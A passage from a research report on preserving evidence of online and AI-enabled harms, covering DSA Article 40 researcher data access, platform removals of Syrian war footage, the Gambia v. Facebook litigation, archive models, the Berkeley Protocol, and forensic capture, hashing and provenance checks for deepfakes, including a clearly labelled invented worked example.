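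They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish coordinator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, 114 calendar days later, which is close to the 112 in the table. It found that the team had not met five of the seven conditions. The researchers had not proved their status, shown in enough detail that they were independent of commercial interests, or demonstrated adequate security. They also had not justified the data and time periods they requested, or explained how they would publish results while protecting personal data.

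Some of these problems were easy to avoid. The team failed to prove that its members worked at universities because its documents were not in English or Irish, the only languages accepted by Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán. The team had filed with the Dutch coordinator and expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but the Dutch assessment was only an opinion and the decision fell under Irish law.

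The team was otherwise unusually well prepared. Two members had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on using Article 40, and the team's security plan followed standards accepted for earlier research grants. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that applicants should treat a request as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data-protection officer from the beginning. They also admitted that they had applied before the Dutch and Irish coordinators published much of their guidance.

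We can learn little from the rejection about whether researchers can obtain removed content, because the application failed on other grounds and the coordinator never considered whether TikTok still had the reported posts. The case does show that even experienced researchers can lose almost four months before any platform has to respond.

Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media companies, and the main topics included illegal content, advertising and AI features. The next day, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that, according to a Commission official, no researcher had yet obtained access but regulators were getting closer to granting it.

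Four months later, no application had been approved. On 16 September, Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, published notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social-science institute. According to the notes, coordinators ask applicants several rounds of questions before considering approval. By that date, about 80 working days had passed since the Commission counted the 49 applications. For each application that had not been withdrawn, the coordinators must therefore have rejected it, extended their own deadline or missed that deadline.

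No later report of an approval had appeared by early December. The procedure was still new to some national regulators. Slovenia's regulator, for example, scheduled an introductory event for researchers on 2 December and planned to write national guidelines in 2027 (Hunsky, 2026, in *AKOS*).

The absence of approvals does not prove that Article 40 has failed. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, a 2025 paper, predicted that the first requests would be slow because researchers and regulators had different expectations, with researchers interested in open scientific inquiry and regulators concerned about legal liability. Better guidance should reduce that problem, but it will do less about the workload in Ireland, where one authority has to decide on requests for data from most of the largest services.

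Funding is another difficulty. Klinger and colleagues warn that researchers must secure funding before they apply, while funders may want proof of data access first. The delegated regulation is more flexible, since Recital 12 lets applicants report that a funding decision is pending. But a team without money would struggle to show that it could pay for secure storage and specialist staff.

### Privacy and security objections

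Platforms opposed broad access while the Commission was writing the rules. According to Bruns's notes on Weller's talk, they argued that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers might handle them carelessly. The Cambridge Analytica scandal is a precedent for this concern, because data that an academic had collected through a Facebook app ended up with a political consultancy.

Weller replied that platforms sell some of the same data. This is a good answer to a company that refuses to share public posts it also sells to marketers, but a weaker one for removed intimate images, which platforms do not sell and which can harm the person shown each time someone new sees them.

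The safeguards for vetted researchers address much of the risk of a leak. The coordinator can require researchers to work in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where they can analyse the data but cannot take copies away. Under Article 9 of the delegated regulation, the system's operator must give each researcher an individual login, restrict access to the approved data and log who uses it. Matheson notes that the coordinator can withdraw access if a researcher stops meeting the conditions.

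Platforms can also object that sharing details of their moderation systems would reveal trade secrets or help people evade moderation. Article 12 requires the coordinator to consider how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether the security conditions would reduce it. Recital 21 adds that commercial considerations can justify a more secure way of providing the data, but do not automatically justify a refusal.

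These safeguards do not fully answer the objection of a victim who wants nobody else to see her image. Researchers must request only the data they need, which gives her some protection. A researcher studying removal times, for example, has no good reason to see the images. One studying whether the platform wrongly rejects complaints may need a small sample of images, but not the whole archive. For CSAM, criminal law may prohibit researchers from viewing the material at all.

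The privacy rules also make findings harder to check. Vetted researchers may not share the data with anyone outside the approved application, including peer reviewers, or reuse it for another project. An incident database could publish their conclusions but not the underlying records.

A second team that wanted to test the results would have to apply separately and wait for approval, and by then the platform might have deleted the posts. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that journals may need new forms of review for highly sensitive research. One option would be to let a reviewer work in the same secure environment, but under the current rules the reviewer would have to be part of the original application or get separate approval. The platform or the operator would also have to keep the data long enough for the review.

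### ChatGPT as a search engine

In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The DSA's special duties begin four months after a company is notified of its designation, so they should start to apply to ChatGPT around December. Researchers could then request data about it under Article 40.

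It is less clear how much of ChatGPT researchers could study. Weller explained that the Commission used the search-engine category because ChatGPT can search the web and the DSA has no category for very large AI services. A request about how ChatGPT selects and summarises websites clearly fits that category, but OpenAI could argue that a conversation in which the chatbot gives advice without searching falls outside it.

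A narrow interpretation would exclude many possible AI-enabled harms. If ChatGPT gave a teenager dangerous advice about self-harm, a researcher might want to know how often similar conversations occurred and whether OpenAI's safeguards detected them, but those conversations might not involve web search. A broad interpretation would be more useful for research, since users move between searching and ordinary conversation in the same chat. The Commission or a court may have to settle the question.

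Even a broad interpretation would not require OpenAI to keep the conversations. It could still answer that the requested data no longer existed.

### The UK and the United States

The UK has no equivalent procedure in operation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create rules on researchers' access to information about online safety, but the details were still under discussion in September 2026. That month, an expert taskforce set up by Smart Data Research UK, a publicly funded programme, published its final proposals. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) reports that the taskforce found significant barriers to research on subjects such as children's safety and misinformation, and proposed steps towards a more secure system of access.

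*Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026), by the report's lead author, explains the need for such a system. Governments and companies are introducing new protections for children, such as time limits on social media, and outsiders need data to find out whether these protections work. The same argument applies to rules on removing deepfakes. For researchers to study removed images, the UK would have to decide how long platforms must keep them and who may see them.

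The United States has no comparable federal right of access. Senators introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2022 and 2023, but it did not become law. American researchers can apply under Article 40 because the DSA does not limit applicants to people in the EU. But their project must concern risks in the EU, so they could not use Article 40 to investigate what happened to the images in Westfield.

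## What did human-rights investigators learn when platforms removed their evidence?

In the summer of 2017, YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos, and it took down hundreds of thousands of recordings connected with the Syrian war. War-crimes investigators lost evidence to these fast removals. They had no right of access to what YouTube had taken down, so they came to depend on copies that they or others had already made. Researchers could not apply for removed posts under Article 40 until about eight years later.

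### How filters caught footage of the Syrian war

*Caught in the Net* (Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues, 2019) explains how a company builds such a filter. The company collects a large set of videos that it considers extremist, such as propaganda from the Islamic State (ISIS), and trains a program to recognise similar ones. But an activist's video of an execution can look much like the killers' video of it. The difference is often who posted the video and why, which the footage alone may not show.

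When companies share a blocking database, one company's mistake can spread to the others. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set up a common database of hashes for terrorist content. If one company adds a file's hash, the others may block the file even when the person uploading it is documenting a crime. Al Jaloud and colleagues objected that no outside body checked the entries and that no major platform published its error rate.

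Early reports disagree about the scale of the removals. The Intercept (2017) reported that YouTube had almost overnight shut down 900 groups and individuals documenting the war in Syria. Hadi al-Khatib, co-founder of the Syrian Archive, which preserves footage of the conflict, told The New Arab that he had reviewed around 900 groups and individuals and found that YouTube had closed some 180 channels since June. The higher figure may therefore be the number he reviewed, not the number YouTube closed. His group persuaded YouTube to restore about 20 channels with some 400,000 videos, while another 150,000 videos awaited a decision.

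YouTube had good reasons to act against ISIS propaganda. In *Video Unavailable* (2020), Human Rights Watch agreed that companies should promptly remove content that could incite violence, but criticized them for having no system to preserve the removed material and give investigators access to it. The AI Incident Database lists the removals themselves as an incident because an automated system allegedly obstructed investigations.

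### Copy first, sort later

The Syrian Archive began work in 2014 and is now part of Mnemonic, a non-profit that also runs a Yemeni Archive. It copies footage before establishing whether it is genuine or important, because a filter can remove a video faster than a person can check it. The work is demanding for small organisations. Texas Public Radio (2017) described a group of six people trying to recover lost Syrian videos while downloading new ones every day.

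Copying without sorting produces an enormous pile of files. In Global Voices' *'Envision a new war'* (2019), Al-Khatib said the data were "useless" unless someone labelled them and made them searchable. The Syrian Archive sorted its evidence of chemical attacks into a database that links 861 videos and other material from 193 sources to 212 suspected attacks between 2012 and 2018. According to Global Voices, France's foreign ministry and a UN commission had confirmed 163 attacks, while Human Rights Watch and seven other organisations had confirmed at least 85. The standards of proof differ, so the Syrian Archive's higher figure doesn't establish that the others missed real attacks. But anyone who doubts an entry in the database can check the footage.

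The value of a copy may become clear only years later. In July 2019 Nick Waters, an investigator at the research group Bellingcat, found a YouTube video of a 2015 airstrike in Yemen that had reportedly killed at least 55 civilians. It was clearer than any he had seen and showed the landscape well enough to establish where the bombs fell. When he tried to watch it again the next day, it was gone. YouTube would not give him a copy, but in 2020 he learned that the Yemeni Archive had one.

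An archive also makes it easier to challenge removals, because its staff know exactly what is missing. By 2020 Mnemonic had helped restore 650,357 items. Rudaw reported that one restored account belonged to Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently, an activist group that recorded ISIS abuses, and that the restored videos were only a fraction of those removed.

### How much disappeared

*Video Unavailable* brought together the best figures for these losses.

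| Collection | Items checked | No longer online | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian Archive, YouTube videos | 1,748,358 | 361,061 | 21% |
| Syrian Archive, tweets | 1,039,566 | 121,178 | 12% |
| Yemeni Archive, YouTube videos | 444,199 | 61,236 | 14% |
| Yemeni Archive, tweets | 192,998 | 15,860 | 8% |
| Links in Human Rights Watch reports | 5,396 | 619 | 11% |

The two archives compared the copies they had saved by June 2020 with what remained online. Human Rights Watch listed every Facebook, Twitter and YouTube post it had linked to as evidence of abuse since 2007, then tried the links in April 2020.

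None of these counts separates posts that a platform removed from posts that users deleted or made private. Human Rights Watch often couldn't tell which had happened from the error messages, some of which read only "Video unavailable". The table therefore overstates how many items platforms removed. In both archives, YouTube videos disappeared at nearly twice the rate of tweets. That may be because YouTube's filter caused many of the losses, but the two services also differ in who uses them and what people post.

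The figures probably understate how much evidence was lost. They cover only items that someone had copied or cited before removal, and they exclude videos that were later restored or that a filter blocked before anyone could watch them. YouTube removed about 6.1 million videos in the first three months of 2020. Software flagged 93% of them, and about half of those were removed before any user had seen them. Many were spam, but nobody outside the company could find out how many showed a crime.

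*The Hidden Risks of Platform Control Over Historical Memory* (Gribanova, 2025) cites 1,050 cases in which Facebook and Instagram removed or restricted content about the Gaza war during its first 30 days. It also cites more than 25,000 "digital violations" against Palestinian content that the monitoring group Sada Social recorded in 2024. These figures suggest that the problem outlasted the Syrian war, but they include restrictions on political speech and don't show how many posts documented an attack or whether anyone had saved a copy. They therefore only weakly support the paper's statement that platforms removed millions of records of violence.

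### What saved footage achieved

On 23 July 2017, a video appeared on social media showing a Libyan commander, Mahmoud al-Werfalli, reading from a document and ordering gunmen to shoot rows of kneeling prisoners. Nine days later, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and other atrocities, requested a warrant for al-Werfalli's arrest. The judges granted it on 15 August.

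The International Criminal Court's *Warrant of Arrest* (2017) accuses al-Werfalli of murdering 33 people in seven incidents, either personally or by ordering others to shoot. The judges describe each incident from video, including what he wore, what he said and which hand he fired with. They also give the date each recording appeared online. According to Human Rights Watch, this was the first time social media videos had played such an important part in starting an ICC investigation into particular crimes.

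*Big Tech Can Help Bring War Criminals to Justice*, a Foreign Affairs essay republished by Majalla, argues that prosecutors would have had no case without the videos. That is probably true of the individual killings, but the judges also relied on witness interviews, military orders and reports by outside organisations to help establish al-Werfalli's rank and the armed conflict around him. They had to find only "reasonable grounds to believe" that he had committed the crimes, a lower standard than a conviction requires. Gunmen killed him in Benghazi in March 2021, so the footage was never tested at trial.

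Investigators had been following the killings as they happened, which is unusual for the ICC, so they could save the videos in time. Edwards (2017), in *YouTube Removals Threaten Evidence and the People that Provide it*, notes that YouTube quickly removed the video of one incident, in which four captives were shot. An investigator who started a year later might have found that the video was gone.

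National courts have convicted people with similar evidence. Human Rights Watch knew of at least ten cases in Germany, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden in which prosecutors used videos or photographs shared on social media. In 2016, Swedish investigators looking into an asylum seeker, Haisam Omar Sakhanh, found a video of him taking part in the execution of seven captured soldiers in 2012, which the New York Times had published in September 2013. A court sentenced him to life in prison in 2017. If a platform had removed the only copy in 2013 and kept it for six months or a year, as under today's retention duties, the video would have been deleted before the investigators looked for it.

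Uploaders can destroy evidence by removing their own videos. In 2015 the US-led coalition against ISIS posted a video of what it called an airstrike on a car-bomb factory near Mosul. Bassim Razzo recognised the buildings as his home and his brother's. The strike had killed four members of his family. The coalition took the video down after a journalist asked about it, but she and her colleague had already saved a copy. The video became an important part of an investigation for The New York Times Magazine, which found that coalition strikes killed civilians far more often than the coalition had admitted.

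The harm from missing footage is harder to demonstrate, because investigators seldom know what a lost video showed. The clearest documented harms are delays and near misses. When lawyers asked Bellingcat for its findings on the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, the group discovered that much of its source material had gone offline and spent a long time looking for other copies. A European police officer told Human Rights Watch that he can usually learn about removed content from online discussion of it, then ask the company for it. If a filter blocks a video before anyone has mentioned it, he may have no case to pursue.

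### The Gambia's attempt to get Facebook's Myanmar records

Facebook preserved some of what it removed in Myanmar, but The Gambia still could not get all the evidence it wanted. Myanmar's army drove more than 740,000 members of the Rohingya minority into Bangladesh in a campaign that began in August 2017. Officials had used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, sometimes through pages with innocent-sounding names such as "Let's Laugh Casually". In 2018 Facebook took down hundreds of pages and accounts linked to the military and stored their contents.

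The Gambia brought a genocide case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states. To prove genocide, it had to show intent, and it believed Myanmar officials' posts and messages would help. In June 2020 it asked a US court to order Facebook to hand them over, under a law that lets American courts collect evidence for foreign and international tribunals.

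Facebook agreed to produce the public posts, but argued that the Stored Communications Act barred it from disclosing private pages and messages. This 1986 privacy law generally forbids a communications company from revealing the contents of messages in "electronic storage", which includes copies the company keeps "for purposes of backup protection". The dispute therefore depended on whether a copy still counts as a backup after the company has removed the original from its service.

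In September 2021, Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia granted most of The Gambia's request in *Republic of the Gambia v. Facebook, Inc* (2021). Just Security considered his most significant finding to be that the Stored Communications Act did not protect content a platform had removed for breaking its rules. That finding could have made it much easier for international tribunals to request such content.

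Judge James Boasberg reversed that part in December, in the same court's *Application Pursuant to 28 U.S.C. 1782 et al v. Facebook, Inc* (2021). He reasoned that a backup is a copy kept in case of loss. Facebook kept removed material partly to restore accounts after successful appeals, and partly in case a body such as the UN lawfully asked for it. Both purposes fitted the definition. He also warned that if removal ended the Act's protection, as the magistrate's reading implied, a company could close anyone's account and then give the private messages to whomever it liked.

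The Gambia asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that foreign officials were not "users" protected by the Act and that people who broke Facebook's rules were not authorised users either. In March 2022, 21 months after the original request, he rejected both arguments in *Republic of the Gam. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2022).

Boasberg's concern about privacy is serious, because a rule that exposed the generals' messages would also have exposed those of a dissident whom Facebook had banned by mistake. But the result leaves a government suing over genocide with no equivalent to the warrant that American police can get for private messages. Faruqui wrote, in a passage quoted by the American Society of International Law, that "an update to the SCA is sorely needed".

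By late 2021, Facebook had shared about 1.5 million pages of material, in 13 batches, with the UN's investigative body for Myanmar. That body prepares files for prosecutors and cannot itself hold Myanmar responsible. Other international investigators also depend on cooperation. The ICC cannot compel an American company to produce evidence, so it sometimes asks the police in a member country to make the request on its behalf.

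### Who should hold the archive

*Digital Lockers*, a report by the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, examines how to store such material. According to Human Rights Watch, it sorts archives into five models and assesses the strengths and weaknesses of each. The Foreign Affairs essay distinguishes existing archives by who holds the content, who submits it, whether the law compels companies to preserve it, and who may see it. The following comparison applies those distinctions to three existing arrangements and one proposal, using arguments from Human Rights Watch and the centre's then director, Alexa Koenig.

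| Arrangement | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company keeps what it removes | Facebook's Myanmar records | The file stays with its metadata and account details | The company decides what to keep, and the law may stop it from sharing |
| The law makes companies send copies to an outside body | NCMEC, for CSAM | The archive receives material that no outsider has seen | It requires a clear definition of what to send, and close ties to one government |
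| An independent group copies public posts | Syrian Archive | It needs no cooperation from the platform | It misses blocked uploads and private account data |
| Platforms supply an independent restricted archive | Human Rights Watch's proposal | Investigators, journalists and academics could all apply for access | It would need legal authority, money and rules on what to include |

When Thompson interviewed Koenig for *Social media companies are facing pressure to start archiving war crimes evidence* in 2022, she saw a need for separate archives for public memory, legal evidence and social science. Campaigners had once wanted a single collection open to everyone, but lawyers objected that exposing sensitive footage could get people killed. ICC judges had told Koenig that they would prefer to receive content directly from the platform, with its metadata and an unbroken record of custody. But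 companies were not set up to run evidence archives, and an intermediary might handle requests better.

The legal duty to report CSAM already combines removal with preservation, but "war crime" is a much harder category for moderators to apply. The CSAM model works partly because most countries ban possession of the material whatever the purpose, so a moderator seldom needs to ask why someone posted it. Governments may also be suspects in war crimes, which is why Human Rights Watch wanted an archive independent of any state. Koenig suggested a simpler rule, under which platforms could keep for longer any graphic content that their filters catch from a particular place and period, such as Ukraine after the 2022 invasion, and let investigators decide later what it proves.

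In its 2021 decision on Donald Trump's suspension, the Oversight Board, Meta's own appeals body, recommended that Facebook preserve evidence of grave human-rights violations and, where appropriate, share it with the competent authorities. It also asked the company to explain how researchers could obtain information that had once been public. The board repeated the call for preservation in 2023, in a case about a video of Armenian prisoners of war. Meta does not have to follow these recommendations.

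Other proposals would give the task to public bodies. White (2023), in *Closing cases with open-source*, argues for a permanent international investigative body, so that each new war doesn't need its own organisation and standards. Gribanova proposes that EU law require removed war-crimes evidence to be stored securely, with access for courts and investigators but not for the government that requested the removal.

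### How far the lessons apply to AI-enabled harms

Copying early matters just as much for AI-generated images. CCDH needed its earlier records of Grok images of likely children to show how many had left public view, much as the Syrian Archive needs its copies to count missing videos. The Mosul case adds the practical rule that investigators should save evidence before contacting the person who posted it. An adult victim of a deepfake could record the image, its address and the time before she reports it, since a successful report will remove the post. If the deepfake shows a minor, however, saving a copy may itself be a crime.

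But investigators can learn less from an outsider's copy of a deepfake than from a copy of a war video. Human Rights Watch established where a cluster-bomb attack in Yemen took place by matching landmarks in the footage to satellite images. A fake nude contains no such clues to where someone typed the prompt. The most useful context is in the app's logs and the platform's account records, which volunteers can't download, so companies have to preserve more of the evidence of AI-enabled harms themselves.

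The al-Werfalli videos mattered because they showed real killings. A synthetic image proves that someone made it and, if there is a record of the post, that someone spread it, but not that the event it depicts happened. An archive that receives an AI-generated video of an airstrike should keep it if it might expose a propaganda campaign, and should label it clearly so that nobody later counts the people in it as real victims.

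In this respect deepfakes are closer to the Myanmar posts, which The Gambia wanted as evidence of what officials had said and intended. A 2019 Dutch case is even closer. A court convicted a man of a war crime after he posed beside a corpse on a crucifix in Syria and posted the photograph on Facebook. Publishing the picture was part of the outrage on the dead man's dignity, just as sharing a fake nude is part of the injury to the person shown. In such cases the image proves little without a record of who posted it.

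Myanmar also shows why access rules should exist before a crisis. Facebook had stored the evidence, but The Gambia spent almost two years arguing over who could see it. The Commission's order to X could lead to a similar dispute over the Grok records. Boasberg's reasoning extends beyond genocide and foreign governments. Other courts don't have to follow it, but if they did, a girl suing over a deepfake might be unable to make the platform produce the private messages in which her classmates shared it, and would have to seek them from the classmates.

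The lesson about publicity transfers worst, because public display can be a legitimate aim for a war archive but should never be one for an archive of sexual deepfakes. Many witnesses film atrocities because they want the world to see them, and the Syrian Archive could reasonably count 650,000 restored items as a success. The girl in Lafourche Parish needed adults to believe that the images existed, but putting them back online would have hurt her again. War footage can also raise problems of consent and safety. Prisoners whom al-Werfalli's men filmed before killing them never agreed to appear, and a witness may want a prosecutor to see a video that would be dangerous to publish.

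The argument against automated removal is also weaker for sexual deepfakes. A filter that blocks every copy of an execution video will block posts by reporters and activists as well as ISIS supporters. Far fewer people have a good reason to repost a fake nude of a classmate, so a platform can block matching copies with less risk to lawful speech.

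## How is a copy made that a court or auditor can trust?

An investigator who copies a post before a platform removes it may later have to convince a judge that the copy is accurate. The person who posted it can claim that the investigator edited the picture or invented the post, and nobody can check the copy against the original. The investigator therefore needs records that a sceptical stranger can verify.

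The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) sets out a procedure for making trustworthy copies of material that anyone can find online. It recommends no particular software, because tools change faster than principles. The UN human-rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at Berkeley published it after workshops with investigators, lawyers and technologists, and OHCHR issued a final edition in 2022.

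### Plan, collect, preserve, verify, analyse

| Step | What the investigator does | What the investigator writes down |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the question, divides the work and assesses the risks | Objectives, timetable, each person's role, who might have to testify, rules for keeping and deleting data |
| Search and assess | Finds posts and decides which to copy | Search terms that led to each post; assumptions, marked as such; why the post seems relevant |
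| Collect | Copies the post and its surroundings | Web address, source code, metadata, comments, collector's name, time, hash of each file |
| Preserve | Stores an untouched copy and makes working copies | Every transfer, copy, change and deletion, with the date and the person responsible |
| Verify | Tests the source, the file and the content | Each test and its result |
| Analyse | Draws conclusions, using working copies only | Translations, format changes and software used |

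The Protocol treats three items as the minimum for a court: the web address, the page's source code and an image of the whole page. Courts' requirements differ, so it is safer to collect everything in the table.

Investigators should normally decide whether a post is relevant before copying it, partly to protect people who have nothing to do with the case. But if a platform is likely to remove the post, the Protocol advises saving the best available version at once and checking it afterwards, as the Syrian Archive does.

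Investigators keep notes on their searches so that a defence lawyer can see whether they looked for evidence that might clear the accused. They need to record how they found each useful post, but not every search result.

### Why a screenshot is weak

A screenshot shows what appeared on one screen. It is easy to fake, because anyone can edit a page's text in their own browser before taking one. It also leaves out the page's source code, the data attached to each file and all but one frame of a video. Under the Protocol, a screenshot may be enough for an investigator's own notes, but possible evidence needs a more thorough capture.

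A web-archive file, or WARC, is much more complete. When a browser opens a post, it sends requests to the platform's server, which replies with text, images and video. *The stack*, a guide from the web-archiving service Archive-It, explains that a WARC stores those requests and replies in full. According to the Library of Congress' *WARC, Web ARChive file format*, each record in the file carries a date, and the file can also include the network address of the machine that made the capture and the reason for making it. Software can later use the file to replay the page.

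A WACZ is a ZIP file that holds one or more WARCs, an index, a list of the saved pages with their times, and a manifest that gives the size and hash of each file. Webrecorder, the open-source project behind the format, designed it so that people could email an archive or carry it on a USB stick without separating the pages from the information about them.

Neither format proves what the platform sent. The encryption websites use does not let a visitor prove this to anyone else, as Kreymer, Cushman and Summers acknowledge in *WACZ Signing and Verification*. A skilled forger could write a WARC for a page that never existed. A court therefore has to trust the person who made the copy, or find a second copy that someone else made independently.

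### Hashes, timestamps and access logs

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns the word "hello" into a 64-character code that begins 2cf24dba, while the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There are about 10^77 possible codes, so an altered file has a negligible chance of matching the original's code by accident.

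To check a file, an archivist computes its hash again and compares it with the one recorded at collection. If the hashes match, the file is unchanged. If they differ, something has changed, but the hashes don't show what, or whether it matters. Adding a subtitle and replacing a face both produce a completely different hash.

A dishonest archivist could alter the video, compute a new hash and write it over the old one. A trusted timestamp from an outside service guards against this. The archivist sends the hash to a timestamp authority, which adds the date and time from a reliable clock, signs the result with a cryptographic key that only it holds, and returns a token that anyone can check. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out the standard procedure, and free software such as OpenSSL can request and check the tokens.

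The timestamping authority receives only the file's hash, so the archivist doesn't have to show the video to anyone. The timestamp token doesn't identify who requested it. It shows that the file existed by a certain date, but the file could be years older. A forged file can also get a valid timestamp.

Hash methods can become insecure over time. Adams and colleagues used MD5 and SHA-1 as examples, and researchers have since produced pairs of different files that have the same hash under each method. An archive that keeps evidence for decades should compute new hashes with a stronger method and timestamp them while the old method is still secure.

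An access log records who opened, copied or moved a file, and when. It supports the chain of custody, which is the record of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it. The International Criminal Court requires this record in chronological order, along with the identity of the source, according to The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters*. If the people who handle the files can also edit the log, it is little better as evidence than their own account.

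### A fake video, saved an hour before removal

In this invented example, a video appears on the morning of 14 October 2026, four days before a mayoral election. In it, a candidate seems to announce that she will close the town's hospital. Maria Ortiz, who monitors elections for a university, finds the post at 12:50. The candidate is an adult and the video contains nothing sexual, so Ortiz can lawfully copy it for her research if she follows data-protection rules.

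The person making the copy opens the post without logging in and starts recording with a browser extension. She plays the video to the end, because the extension saves only what the browser loads. She opens the full description and the first comments, takes a screenshot of the whole page and downloads the video separately. Then she disconnects from the internet and replays her copy to check that it works.

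Next she hashes each file, puts the hashes in a list, hashes the list and gets a timestamp token for that final hash, so one token covers everything she saved. Her record follows the Protocol's collection form, with extra fields for AI content. The hashes are shortened here.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | 2026-014, fake videos in the mayoral election |
| Reason for copying | Candidate denies making the statement; removal likely |
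| Collector | M. Ortiz, not logged in, network address 192.0.2.44 |
| Start and end | 14 October 2026, 13:04:10 to 13:12:52 UTC |
| Web address | Full address of the post, with the platform's video number |
| Posting context | Account name; posted 07:41 UTC; caption; 18,400 views; first 50 of 212 comments |
| AI label | None on the video or in the description |
| Files | WACZ, downloaded video, source code, full-page image |
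| Provenance signals | No signed metadata; SynthID watermark detected |
| AI tool and version | Unknown |
| SHA-256 of the video | 7c41e09b…d25f |
| SHA-256 of the hash list | a8036d1e…90b4 |
| Timestamp | Token for the hash list, 13:15:31 UTC |
| Software | Browser, extension and timestamp tool, with version numbers |

The platform removes the post at 14:06. Ortiz's archive stores three copies on two kinds of storage, with one copy in another city, as the Protocol recommends. Staff study a separate working copy and don't touch the other three.

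On 2 December the archive runs a routine check and finds that the hash of the main copy of the video is e90a57c2…113d instead of the recorded 7c41e09b…d25f. The access log shows that an assistant opened that copy on 19 November. He had meant to add subtitles to the working copy but saved over the wrong file. The other two copies still match the recorded hash. The archive replaces the damaged copy with one of them, keeps the altered file under a new name and writes down the mistake.

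If the assistant had also edited the hash list to hide the change, the list would no longer have matched the code in the timestamp token. He could have requested a new token, but it would have been dated after 19 November.

A court can now be confident that the restored video existed in exactly this form by 13:15 on 14 October. The record does not establish whether the candidate spoke the words or who made the video. The only evidence that the file came from that post is Ortiz's word and her capture. The platform could confirm the source if it kept its own copy, and so could a stranger who saved the post that morning. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Web Archives* describes this kind of technology as creating an "unbreakable digital chain of custody", but the chain begins only when someone makes the copy.

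Ortiz still has to verify the content. She could search for a genuine speech that someone may have altered, check where the candidate was when the video was supposedly filmed, and examine the account's earlier posts. Even if she finds no earlier copy online, someone may have shared the video in a private group first. The Protocol also warns against letting untrained people identify someone by their face, and convincing deepfakes are another reason to be careful.

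### What AI-generated files require

Platforms usually compress and convert uploaded videos, so the version viewers can save is a different file from the one the AI tool produced, even if the two look identical. If police later find the original on a suspect's phone, its hash won't match the hash of Ortiz's copy. They would have to compare what the two videos show, perhaps using perceptual hashes, which match files that look alike.

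An investigator should try to get the original file from its maker or from someone who received it directly. The original may carry provenance metadata, a record of how the file came to exist. The main standard for this metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. An AI tool or camera that uses the standard attaches a signed statement, called Content Credentials, which can describe what made the file, when, and how someone later edited it.

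*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a C2PA statement as "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent". Such a statement can be the best available evidence of which tool produced a video. A missing statement means very little, because a screenshot or an ordinary upload can remove it.

According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the standard lets a signature leave part of a file unprotected, and a checker won't detect changes there. A SHA-256 hash covers the whole file, so an investigator who computes one at collection can detect any later change. An image of the Content Credentials logo is poor evidence because anyone can paste the logo onto a picture, as *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) points out. The investigator should instead run the file through a checking tool and save the result, including the signer's name.

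A watermark is a signal within the image or sound itself. It holds less information than a C2PA statement but survives more kinds of processing. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends using the two together, partly because a conflict between them gives an investigator a specific reason to look further. Neither can show whether a caption is true. For example, a genuine photograph of a flood may be captioned with the name of the wrong town.

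### How often the signals survive

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent test. On 21 September 2026, the researchers used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen of the files carried signals that a computer could read. The researchers uploaded them to four platforms, waited a day to see which posts the platforms labelled as AI-generated, then downloaded the files.

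| Platform | Uploads labelled as AI | Could ordinary viewers download the posts? |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | Videos only |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | Yes |
| X | 7 of 17 | Images only |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | No |

The platforms had stripped most of the original signals. Those that remained were mainly ones that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could detect, such as Google's SynthID watermark. In the invented example, Ortiz found SynthID but no signed metadata, and this test suggests that combination should be common. She couldn't tell from it which company's tool made the video, because Rijsbosch and colleagues found SynthID in files from Google, OpenAI and Runway.

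The test was small and used one kind of scene, so it can't give a precise survival rate. But an earlier Washington Post test, recorded in the AI Incident Database, had a similar result, with all eight platforms stripping the provenance marker from an AI-generated video.

TikTok often adds its own provenance data to downloads. A C2PA statement in a file saved from TikTok may therefore record that TikTok labelled the video, and contain nothing from the tool that made the video. The signer's name shows whether the statement came from TikTok or from that tool.

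A label on the post may contain information that is no longer in the file. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube sometimes state what prompted a label, and a YouTube description may include a line such as "Info from OpenAI". Some labels appear only after a click or two, so an investigator should open the description before saving the page. On TikTok, Rijsbosch and colleagues could also tell from data in the page's source code whether the creator or the platform had added the label.

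A missing label is weak evidence that a video is real. Indicator posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms in early 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. This was partly because the platforms looked for different signals. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explained that LinkedIn read C2PA statements but ignored the simpler metadata that Meta's tools used, while Instagram apparently did the reverse. Instagram's better result in September suggests that such gaps can close quickly, so an investigator should record the date of the check.

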